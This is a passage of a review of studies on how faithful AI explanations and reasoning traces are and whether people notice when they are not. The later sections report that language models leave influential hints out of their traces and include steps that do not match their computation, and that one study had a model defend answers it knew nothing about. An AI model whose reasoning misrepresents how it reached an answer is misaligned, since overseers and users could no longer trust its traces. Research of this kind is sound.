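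Kares and colleagues also displayed each method's heatmaps differently. They laid Grad-CAM's colours over a clearly visible photo, while LIME's photo was faint and guided backpropagation had none behind it. The original photo appeared above every map, but matching the two took less work with Grad-CAM. Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. Their comparison therefore covers only methods that had already been screened for visual clarity.

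People can also solve many image tasks without the heatmap, which makes good and bad heatmaps seem equally useful. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, people often judged a label correctly when the heatmap had mostly missed the object. Someone who can see that a photo shows a teapot doesn't need to know which part of the photo the network used. This is less of a problem with the leaves than with everyday objects, because most people can't classify leaves by eye.

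Finally, the metrics are unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to check whether each metric ranks saliency methods in the same order from one photo to the next. Alpha is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if it is random. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48. That figure included an edge detector, which was easy to tell apart from the real methods. Without it, the highest was 0.37.

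Small changes to a metric also change its scores. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, the scores from the two versions had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77. Localisation scores also depend heavily on object size. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, found that the best of seven methods located 66% of large objects in one collection of artworks but only 9% of small ones.

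In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that they would know exactly which pixels mattered to its output. The network counts pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common colour. They also made it respond unpredictably to colours outside its design, as trained networks can do with unfamiliar images. Deletion tests introduce such colours when they replace pixels, and the researchers concluded that these tests are unreliable measures of faithfulness.

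Random variation between photos matters most when researchers compare single photos, as Nguyen and colleagues did, or averages of three maps, as Kares and colleagues did. Averaging over many photos reduces this variation, but it can't correct a metric that consistently favours one style of map. A weak correlation between deletion scores and benefit to users could therefore mean that faithfulness doesn't help people, or that deletion doesn't measure faithfulness well. To find out which, researchers have to control how faithful the explanations are while keeping their appearance the same.

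## Explanations made less faithful on purpose

Baer and colleagues separated faithfulness from appearance in an experiment with 200 people. They built an artificial task in which they knew which part of the input decided each answer. They drew heatmaps that covered that part to different degrees but otherwise looked alike.

### Heatmaps shifted off the evidence

Each input was a line graph of 200 points. Most of the line was a random walk, which moves up or down by a small random amount at every step. Baer and colleagues added a peak to Class A graphs and a valley to Class B graphs. The peak or valley was 30 points wide, had a height or depth of 1, and could be anywhere on the line.

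Random walks also have peaks and valleys of their own. With steps of about 0.15, a line typically drifts by 0.15 × √30 ≈ 0.8 over 30 points. People could not easily pick out the planted bump by eye because the accidental ones were nearly as large.

One group saw a heatmap whose highlighted stretch matched the planted feature exactly. For the other three groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the highlight sideways so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature, and the rest of the highlight fell on an irrelevant stretch next to it. Even the exact heatmap did not reveal the answer, because it showed only where the feature was, and people still had to see whether the line rose or fell there.

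Participants predicted which class an AI would assign to each graph. In 20 training trials, they learned the AI's answer after each prediction. In 20 test trials, they still saw the heatmap but no longer learned the answer. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the planted feature | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the right pattern afterwards |
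|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Baer and colleagues compared the groups with pairs of tests. One checked whether accuracy fell at all, and the other checked whether the data ruled out a fall of 10 percentage points (two extra mistakes in 20 trials) or more. The second test was needed because failing to detect a fall may only mean that the sample was too small.

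Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, by 14.6 and 16.5 points respectively. It was also significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85% than at 100%, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so there could have been a large fall or none. Accuracy did not fall significantly between 70% and 55%, and the second test ruled out a fall of 10 points.

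Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the heatmap make no difference. A steady decline would fit the data about as well. The estimated losses for the first two steps are similar (6.6 and 8.1 points), and by 70% overlap people were already within 5 points of guessing. A further fall of 10 points would have taken them to 44%, which is below chance, so ruling out a fall that large is little evidence of whether the last 15% of overlap matters.

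Less faithful heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, which the averages don't show. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many others stayed near 50%. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right.

When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, six people in the 100% group, who saw perfect heatmaps, described only the highlighted area and did not mention the line. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 described the pattern correctly, nine described a wrong one and two described none. The 11 who didn't describe it correctly may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the AI's rule, or they may have found the rule hard to put into words.

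### What the ratings picked up

After the test, participants rated five statements about the explanations. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. The share was 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group, although hardly anyone in those two groups could predict what the AI would do.

The ratings fell as the heatmaps got worse, but people may have been reacting to their own mistakes rather than to the heatmaps. In training they learned the AI's answer after every prediction, so people who were guessing could see that they were wrong about half the time. That could lead them to report poor understanding even if they didn't suspect that the highlights were in the wrong place.

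The five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83). Their correlations with accuracy, averaged over the four groups, were 0.24 or less. In the 100% group these correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, while in the other groups most were near zero. Within the 100% group, the link appeared mainly among the high scorers (0.21 to 0.33), with correlations between −0.15 and 0.10 among everyone else.

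Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may reflect understanding only when the explanations are correct. If so, ratings are least informative for evaluators who don't know whether the explanations are faithful, and those evaluators have the most reason to collect ratings.

But a simpler reason for the missing correlations at 70% and 55% is that most of the variation in accuracy was luck. People who guess on 20 two-way questions will differ in accuracy by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 11.2 points. The actual standard deviations in these groups were 13.1 and 12.5 points, so luck accounts for roughly three quarters of the variance, which no rating could have predicted.

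The 85% group is better evidence because its scores varied much more than luck would explain, yet most of the correlations were still near zero. But with 51 people, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero extends about 0.28 on either side, which reaches the weakest correlation in the 100% group. Baer and colleagues planned the accuracy comparisons in advance but call the analysis of ratings exploratory, and that analysis needs repeating with more people.

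The design has other limits. Baer and colleagues used no trained model and no real explanation method, and real methods may produce errors other than a sideways shift. The simulated AI was always right, so a heatmap that was wrong about the AI was also wrong about the graph. The experiment therefore can't show how people react to a faithful explanation of a bad model. Finally, because every group had a heatmap, the near-chance scores could mean that the shifted heatmaps gave too little information or that they drew people's attention away from the right place.

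### Random highlights and trust

Baer and colleagues chose abstract graphs so that participants would have no expectations about what a sensible explanation looked like. People do have expectations about explanations of ordinary text, so a bad one can look odd. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested this with tweets and real classifiers in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*.

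Participants first marked 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then judged the same tweets again while seeing a classifier's answers. One classifier was right 97% of the time, another 76%, and a third, trained on reversed labels, 3%. Each classifier's answers came with no explanation, with four highlighted words that had mattered to the answer, or with four highlighted words picked at random.

The researchers checked that the two kinds of highlight differed in faithfulness by giving the classifiers only the four highlighted words. The classifiers gave their original answer 97% to 100% of the time with the faithful highlights and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones. The table gives average scores for trust and perceived understanding from the 286 valid responses.

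| Classifier's accuracy | Trust, no highlights | Trust, faithful | Trust, random | Understanding, no highlights | Understanding, faithful | Understanding, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Replacing faithful highlights with random ones lowered people's trust only in the classifier that was right 76% of the time. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that seeing it make three or four mistakes made people pay more attention. People reported the same trust in the best classifier whether the highlights were faithful or random. The classifier's accuracy affected trust far more than its explanations did.

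Accuracy also affected how predictable people thought the classifiers were. The worst classifier always gave the opposite answer to the best one, so anyone who could predict one could predict the other. Yet people rated the best one's predictability at about 3 and the worst one's at about 2.

People's behaviour did not match their reported trust, because the group that saw no highlights reported the most trust but was misled least often. When the best classifier was wrong and the participant had been right, people switched to the wrong answer in 36% of cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. These percentages are uncertain, because each group had only about 32 people and the classifier was so accurate that each person had only about one chance to be misled. Papenmeier and colleagues say the measure needs further validation.

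The random highlights in Papenmeier and colleagues' study were implausible as well as unfaithful, so the results don't show that people can notice unfaithful highlights when a classifier makes mistakes. A faithful highlight on an offensive tweet will often mark the insult, while a random one may mark "the" or "today". People could have disliked the random words without any idea of what the classifier used. The study leaves open whether people would also reject highlights that look meaningful but are unfaithful.

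*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) has a similar difficulty with photos of faces. All participants saw predictions from the same strong model. The heatmap came from that model, from a model that had learned a spurious pattern, or from a random process that highlighted the background. The paper concludes that such heatmaps had limited effectiveness. Even if people had trusted the random maps less, it could have been because a highlighted background is an obviously odd way to explain a prediction about a face.

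### Experts who knew the faithfulness score

Researchers have to vary faithfulness and plausibility independently to separate the two. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, did so with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Participants imagined advising an organisation on whether to adopt image classifiers, and rated each one from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). For each classifier they saw one image with a heatmap and a faithfulness score.

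The heatmap highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part, and the score was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). The researchers drew the heatmaps by hand and invented the scores. They told participants what the scores meant and that every classifier was 97% accurate.

The images were chest X-rays, which doctors know how to read, and butterflies, which few people can tell apart without training. Han and colleagues taught both groups to tell two butterfly species apart, but taught only the students to tell male from female monarchs. So each group was expert in some tasks and not in others.

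If the score is high, the heatmap is good evidence about the classifier, so a careful expert should rate the classifier higher when the highlight is on the relevant part and lower when it is elsewhere. If the score is 0.05, the heatmap is almost no evidence about the classifier, so its position shouldn't affect the rating. The table shows how much higher people rated a classifier when the heatmap was on the relevant part.

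| Group and task | Difference with a high score | Difference with a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 |
| Taught students, butterfly sex | 1.50 | 1.05 |
| First taught group, butterfly species | 1.63 | 1.47 |
| Second taught group, butterfly species | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| Untaught doctors, butterfly sex | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The position of the heatmap still made a large, significant difference in all four expert groups when the score was low. The experts discounted unfaithful heatmaps by only a tenth to two fifths. Several doctors wrote that they checked whether the heatmap was on the relevant anatomy, and one said that this mattered more than the score.

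Han and colleagues also conclude that lay people base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weaker. Raising the score from low to high increased lay people's ratings by 0.45 and 0.80 for butterflies and by 0.32 and 0.09 for X-rays. Only the 0.80 increase was significant after correction for multiple tests. People who can't judge a heatmap may use a score because it is the only thing they can interpret.

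Everyone in this study could see from the score when an explanation was unfaithful, but the experts still relied mostly on plausibility. If the result holds with larger groups and real explanations, experts who see no score are even less likely to consider faithfulness, and hospitals can't assume that medical knowledge makes doctors good judges of it.

### Invented reasons in prose

Written explanations are easier to make up, because a writer can give a sensible reason for almost any output. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2023) tested explanations that had no connection to any model. Eighty people judged whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last, then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers.

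The researchers, not a real AI, chose the predictions, and they made half of them wrong. They also showed half of the participants explanations from ChatGPT, which they had told to justify the prediction with a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

Of the 23 people who commented on how plausible the explanations were, only two called them implausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo, even though the researchers had said that the AI knew only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. One person said that the explanations were plausible individually but contradicted each other.

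People who saw the invented explanations reported slightly more trust than those who saw none (medians of −0.22 and −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire. The explanations did not make people follow the AI more. Seven of the 40 people with explanations changed at least one answer to match the AI's, compared with ten of the 40 without, and the difference was not significant. No group saw faithful explanations, so although people accepted invented reasons, the study did not test whether they would have preferred real ones.

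Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to identify the architectural style of buildings. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o supplied advice and explanations, and the researchers used only buildings for which the advice was right. One group saw explanations that described the correct style. Another saw explanations that pointed to features visible in the photo but described a different style from the one in the advice.

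| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, without support | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 46.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 44.7% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 48.8% |
| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 47.1% |

People were significantly less accurate during the task with incorrect explanations than with correct ones. Since the AI's advice was always right, they must have rejected it more often. Some probably noticed that the explanation didn't fit the advice, and participants could open a description of each style to check. But the group with incorrect explanations rated their trust less than two points lower than the group with correct ones. When people later worked without the AI, the loss in accuracy was not significant after correction (p = 0.085).

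The "incorrect" explanations in this experiment were wrong about the building and inconsistent with the advice. Spitzer and colleagues did not measure what led GPT-4o to its answer, so even the correct explanations may have been unfaithful. The experiment shows that a fault in an explanation can affect people's decisions without being reflected in their ratings. An unfaithful explanation with no factual errors would be harder to notice.

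In the master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) had eight people directly rate the faithfulness of explanations for 100 decisions by a hate speech classifier. GPT wrote most of the explanations, and in one version it was given SHAP scores as a guide. The ratings had almost no correlation (below 0.03) with the thesis's measure of true faithfulness.

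That measure was based on words that human annotators had marked as the reasons for a label, so it captures plausibility, like the annotations in ERASER. The near-zero correlations are therefore poor evidence that people can't detect unfaithfulness. A more useful result is that when the classification was wrong, trust was still 96% to 98% as high as when it was correct.

Most of these people judged each explanation without seeing a better one next to it. In Sharma and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants compared justifications side by side and ranked the deliberately false ones lower.

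### A task in which people could check

In one experiment, people did rate faithful explanations as more accurate, even though each person saw only one kind. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues used simulated users to predict which explanations would help with which tasks, then tested the predictions on 156 real people (*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2024).

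The participants treated imaginary aliens. The explanation was a list of numbers from an "alien researcher", showing how much each measurement, such as pulse or glow, affected a decision. Nofshin and colleagues prepared four kinds of list:

- **Faithful** lists followed the formula behind each decision as closely as possible.
- **Sparse** lists gave non-zero numbers for only two measurements.
- **Robust** lists kept the same numbers from one alien to the next.
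- **Sparse and robust** lists did both.

At the end, participants rated whether the researcher had provided accurate information about how the measurements affect alien health. Faithful lists scored highest.

In one task, a new law forbade doctors to use an alien's glow in a diagnosis, and participants had to decide whether a doctor had used it. They could tell that an explanation was less faithful because they studied ten examples with the correct answer before the test. A sparse list could give 0 for glow even when the doctor had used it, because glow was not among the two largest influences. One participant wrote that they would have liked to rely on the researcher but were unsure, because the list gave 0 for glow even when the doctor had broken the rule.

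That participant could check the explanation directly against the correct answer. "Glow: 0" meant that glow played no part, and the correct answer showed that it had. Baer and colleagues' participants also learned the correct answers in training, but learning that the answer was "Class A" didn't reveal whether the heatmap highlighted the wrong place. Someone who had predicted Class B couldn't tell whether the heatmap was wrong or they had guessed the wrong rule.

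The faults in the alien researcher's lists were also large. In the glow task, someone who multiplied each measurement by its number in the list and added the results would have misdiagnosed about 5% of aliens if the list was faithful, and 41% to 45% if it wasn't. People given faithful lists did significantly better at the task than each of the other groups.

The cover story may also have helped. Nofshin and colleagues removed every mention of AI and presented the explanation as a researcher's best understanding of someone else's decision. People may be more ready to think that a researcher is mistaken about a doctor than that an AI's explanation is mistaken about the AI. Participants also had to pass a comprehension check, which 131 of the 287 recruits failed, so those who remained understood what the numbers meant.

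The most useful kind of list depended on the task. When people had to predict whether an alien's risk score would rise or fall after a measurement changed, those with robust lists tended to do best, although the difference was significant only against sparse lists. The formula in this task combined a steady trend with many small ups and downs. Faithful lists captured the ups and downs around each alien, while robust lists captured the overall trend. A list that is less faithful to the formula near one input can therefore be a better guide to the effect of larger changes.

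The ratings are limited evidence. Each combination of task and list usually had only about ten people, and Nofshin and colleagues collected the ratings mainly to check that people saw the lists as intended. People also rated faithful lists highly for narrowing down the number of measurements to look at, even though these lists did not do that. They may have rated a list highly on several questions because it had helped them. Only four participants wrote that they doubted the explanations, while many others ignored the lists and tried to work out rules from the ten examples.

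## Reasoning traces and explanations written by language models

A language model computes each new word from all the text before it, including text it has written itself. A reasoning trace can therefore affect the answer that follows it, while an explanation written after the answer cannot. One might expect people who want to know how a model reached an answer to find the trace more helpful.

Traces can still be unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. A model calculating the perimeter of a right triangle may write that the longest side is 16 cm, then use the correct value of 13 cm in the next step without mentioning the mistake. Some computation missing from the trace must have corrected it. Models also leave out things that influenced their answers. When researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt, Anthropic's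 Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time.

Barez and colleagues expect a faithful trace's steps to matter to the conclusion, the conclusion to depend on those steps, and the trace to include every important cause, though not every computation. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers involving reasoning traces, and estimate that 21.7% make central claims that would fail if the traces were unfaithful.

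### Judging answers to hard exam problems

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared reasoning traces with explanations written afterwards. The problems were physics, chemistry and maths questions from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation of such a problem but usually couldn't solve it themselves. Each person judged whether each of eight answers from DeepSeek-R1 was correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Half of the answers were wrong.

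There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw one of the following:

- **Trace.** The full text that R1 wrote before answering.
- **Summary.** A summary of the trace in under 250 words, by another model.
- **Defence.** An argument that the answer was correct, also within 250 words.
- **For and against.** Reasons why the answer might be correct, and reasons why it might not.

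After each judgment, people said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The table gives the share of responses in which they said it had. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Said it helped | Answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | not asked | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
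| Trace | 56.5% | 64.5% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 64.0% | 58.5% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Defence | 83.0% | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| For and against | 72.4% | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

People found the defences most helpful for understanding how R1 reached its answer, although the defences contained no information about that. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them from only the problem and R1's answer. It was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. A defence might still happen to describe R1's method.

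The traces came last, although they were the only text in the study that R1 had produced while working out its answers. Readability probably explains much of their low ranking. In one example, where R1 has to evaluate an integral, the trace states a rule, derives it again to check it, solves the problem, rechecks the conditions and then works out how to format the answer. The defence of the same answer is a tidy, textbook-style derivation. The question also called every text "the AI reasoning", so people who read a defence had little reason to suspect that it was anything else.

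The experiment shows that people can think a text explains a model's process even when its writer knew nothing about that process. It can't show that people preferred a less faithful explanation in each case, because it did not measure how faithful R1's traces were.

### Did the explanations create false trust?

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and defences persuade people to accept correct and incorrect answers alike, and that both increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. But false trust was highest in the group that was shown no explanation.

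False trust is a hard measure to interpret because it depends on how many right answers people accept as well as how many wrong ones. Someone who accepts every answer in this study has a false trust of 50%, and so, on average, does someone who tosses a coin. To see whether an explanation makes people fall for more mistakes, one needs the share of wrong answers that they accepted. Half of the answers were wrong, so

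wrong answers accepted = all answers accepted × false trust ÷ 0.5

The rate for wrong answers is 57.3% × 0.473 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 54% without an explanation and 64.5% × 0.419 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 54% with traces. Palod and colleagues also report these rates directly, along with the rates for right answers.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
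| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Defence | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Traces made people accept more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones. Only the defences raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points, and they raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was larger with every kind of explanation than with none.

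Palod and colleagues suggest that false trust was so high among participants who saw no explanations because they knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is probably true, but the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups knew about as little. If those groups did better, it was most likely because they learned something from the explanations.

The groups are too small for a firm conclusion. Each made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the 95% interval for a difference between two groups extends about 14 points either way, even assuming every judgment is independent. No two groups differ by that much in how often they accepted wrong answers. Acceptance of right answers was 14.6 points higher with traces, which is just more than chance would usually produce, but this is one of many possible comparisons.

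Palod and colleagues recommend explanations that argue both sides, which had the lowest false trust. Their advantage depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. If R1 were right nine times in ten and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, their accuracy would be

traces: 0.9 × 75.0% + 0.1 × 46.0% ≈ 72%

for and against: 0.9 × 67.7% + 0.1 × 53.1% ≈ 66%

People shown the arguments for and against would still catch slightly more of the errors, but they would also reject more good answers. People might well accept more answers from a model they knew to be reliable, so this is only a rough guide.

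### When people found the trace helpful

The ratings in this study were, however, strongly related to people's decisions. People accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they called helpful and 35.6% of the others. Yet their judgments were less accurate when they found the trace helpful (55.8%) than when they did not (66.7%).

Combined with the false trust in each set of responses, these figures imply that R1 was right in about 55% of the cases in which people called the trace helpful and about 44% of the others. A helpful rating was therefore weak evidence that an answer was right. People acted as though it were much stronger evidence, accepting about 84% of the wrong answers when they found the trace helpful but only about 22% when they did not.

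Helpful-looking traces may have caused people to accept mistakes. But people judged the answer before they rated the trace, so they may also have said that a trace helped because it agreed with a decision they had already made. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tested people on reasoning with planted flaws, likewise found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's output. People who agreed more and trusted more also detected fewer of the errors.

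For the defences, the corresponding figures are about 60% and 50%, so calling a defence helpful was much less strongly associated with accepting a wrong answer. The text that people most often called helpful was therefore not the one whose ratings best predicted what they did.

### Traces that are useful to models

Developers also use traces for training, often by having a small model imitate the traces of a larger one so that the small model learns to solve similar problems. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether the traces that work best for this training are also the ones people find easiest to interpret.

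Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models to read a set of facts and answer questions about events that happened at the same time. They trained each of the models separately on R1's traces, on summaries of those traces, on explanations that another model wrote from them, and on traces that a program assembled by extracting the relevant facts. R1's traces produced the highest accuracy for three of the four models. The program's traces were correct by construction but were among the worst for training.

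A hundred other people then rated the texts from 1 to 5, with 25 people for each kind. The order was almost reversed.

| Statement | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| The trace left out no important steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The trace agrees with the facts in the passage | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |

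People also found R1's traces far more demanding to read (4.65 out of 5, against 2.31 for the program's traces).

Bhambri and colleagues label the last two statements in the table "faithfulness", but neither concerns faithfulness to the model. One is about whether the argument is complete, and the other is about whether it agrees with the passage people were given. A trace could score 5 on both and have no connection with what the model computed. If the model misread the passage, a faithful trace would have to contradict the passage.

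The program's traces are an extreme example because they did not come from a language model's reasoning and so could not record how a model had reached its answer. Yet people gave them the highest score of the four kinds, 4.86, for the statement that the reasoning helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. As with the defences in Palod and colleagues' study, people seem to have judged instead whether the text made the answer make sense.

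A trace's usefulness for training also doesn't measure its faithfulness. Usefulness depends on what a second model can learn from the text, and R1's traces may have worked well because they were long and varied, or because they resembled text the small models already handled well. The study shows only that developers who choose traces by how well they train models will often choose different ones from developers who choose by how readable people find them.

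### Finding errors in different formats

In those two studies, different writers produced the different formats. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had one model, OpenAI's GPT-5, write all the texts, in six formats. They used only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, then planted one error in some of the texts. Fifty people looked for errors and, at the end of the session, chose the format they preferred overall.

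| Format | Preferred | Located the planted error | Saw an error in a correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Most common of several traces | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

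Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred plans although plain traces helped them more. The preference is slight, since 13 of the 50 people (26%) preferred plans and 11 (22%) preferred plain traces. The difference in false alarms is also uncertain, because each person saw each format only once in that task, and it may come down to about three answers. Plain traces helped people much more with locating errors, and that difference is too large to dismiss in the same way, but plain traces were still not the clear favourite.

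Ratings of individual texts did better than the final choice. Plain traces scored highest for ease of understanding (4.12 out of 5) and for how far people would rely on them (4.04). People may have picked a plan at the end because they liked the idea of one, whereas they gave each rating just after reading a particular text.

A reader who finds a planted error has understood the text, but the text may still not describe what GPT-5 computed, and Lim and colleagues explicitly do not treat the traces as faithful records. Their participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.11 and 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Either some of them were wrong about the structure of the argument, or the question has no single answer.

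### Which sentence influenced the next one

To find out whether readers are right about which steps matter, someone has to measure it in the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, did this by deleting sentences. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, another open Chinese model, had written for 15 grade-school maths problems, and treated each sentence as a step. For a given target sentence, they then did the following:

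1. Delete one earlier sentence and keep everything else up to the target.
2. Have the model write the next sentence again, always choosing the most probable word so that chance plays no part.
3. Have another language model rate how similar the new sentence is in meaning to the original target, from 0 to 10.
4. Count the deleted sentence as an influence if the rating is 2 or lower, and as no influence if it is 8 or higher. Discard the cases in between.

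Levy and colleagues checked 200 of the comparisons by hand and agreed with all of them. They then made 50 multiple-choice questions in which people had to pick the only one of four earlier sentences that had influenced the target. As a hint, people saw what the model wrote instead of the target when the influential sentence was missing.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct option for its source is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead wrote about what it should find first. Another option restates the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres, and looks like the more obvious source.

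The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, got 29.0% of the questions right on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nobody got more than 48%. Participants did no better if they had a background in science or technology, had used AI more, or spent longer on a question.

Participants agreed more often than they would have by guessing. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same answer, but that answer was correct only 40% of the time. Readers evidently share ideas about how the sentences in an argument depend on one another, but these ideas poorly predict what the model would do if a sentence were missing.

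The 29% average also combines quite different results for the two models. People got 37.8% right on R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. Each model had only about 25 questions, so a few on which nearly everyone chose the same wrong answer could account for much of the difference. The small number of questions also makes the overall average uncertain. If accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 50 questions would have a standard error of 3.5 points, nearly as large as the lead over guessing. It is therefore unclear whether people are slightly better than chance at this task, but they are certainly not good at it.

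How much this matters depends on what the deletion test measures, because the test can make a sentence look uninfluential even though the model was using it. In the sprint example, deleting the sentence with the numbers probably made no difference because the model could still get them from the problem statement. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports the same difficulty with deleting single steps. Traces repeat themselves, so a model can recover the right answer from other steps even when an important one is missing.

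The test also concerns the next sentence, not the answer. Both models solve these problems easily. Without "let me break this down", the model would have written a different sentence at that point but very likely reached the same number of metres. Levy and colleagues reasonably argue that readers need to understand how the sentences depend on each other before they can treat the trace as a faithful explanation, but a reader who picked the wrong option might still know the main reason for the answer.

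### Measuring how much a step changes the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's effect on the final answer directly. They stop the model just before the step, let it continue 50 times with some randomness, and count how often it reaches the answer that it originally gave. They then do the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

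advantage = P(original answer | trace including the step) − P(original answer | trace up to the step)

For example, if 40 of 50 continuations that start before a step reach the original answer, and 48 of 50 that start after it do, the step's advantage is 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16. The advantage is negative if the step makes the original answer less likely, and zero if it makes no difference.

The wording of a reasoning step can reveal little about how much the step affects the answer. In one step of a trace on a competition geometry problem, the model writes that there may be an error "in the problem setup" and that it will check again. In another, it writes that there may be an error "in the coordinate assignment for point A". Both sound like routine checks, but the first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94% because it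 uncovered a wrong sign in the point's position.

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changes the probability by more than 0.1. Fifty continuations are too few to detect a change of that size between two neighbouring points, so the team looks for places where the probability moves to a new level and stays there. This lets them pool the continuations from many steps. Only about 2% of steps were consequential in the traces of a small Qwen3 model with its longer "thinking" mode off.

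The researchers then asked language models, acting as judges, to rate each step's advantage from the text of the traces. Judges scored higher when they ranked consequential steps above the others. Because the measured advantages contain random error, even perfectly accurate ratings would not get a perfect score. Du and colleagues estimated the highest realistic score, or noise ceiling, by using half of the continuations to predict the labels derived from the other half.

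The best judge scored only a ninth of the ceiling on problems from five maths datasets, and a sixth of it on problems from another. Training the judges on measured probabilities helped mainly with traces that ended in a wrong answer, where they reached about half of the ceiling, compared with only 10% to 20% of it for traces that ended in a right answer. Part of the difference may be because the consequential step in the wrong-answer traces was often the one in which the model stated its answer, which is easy to spot.

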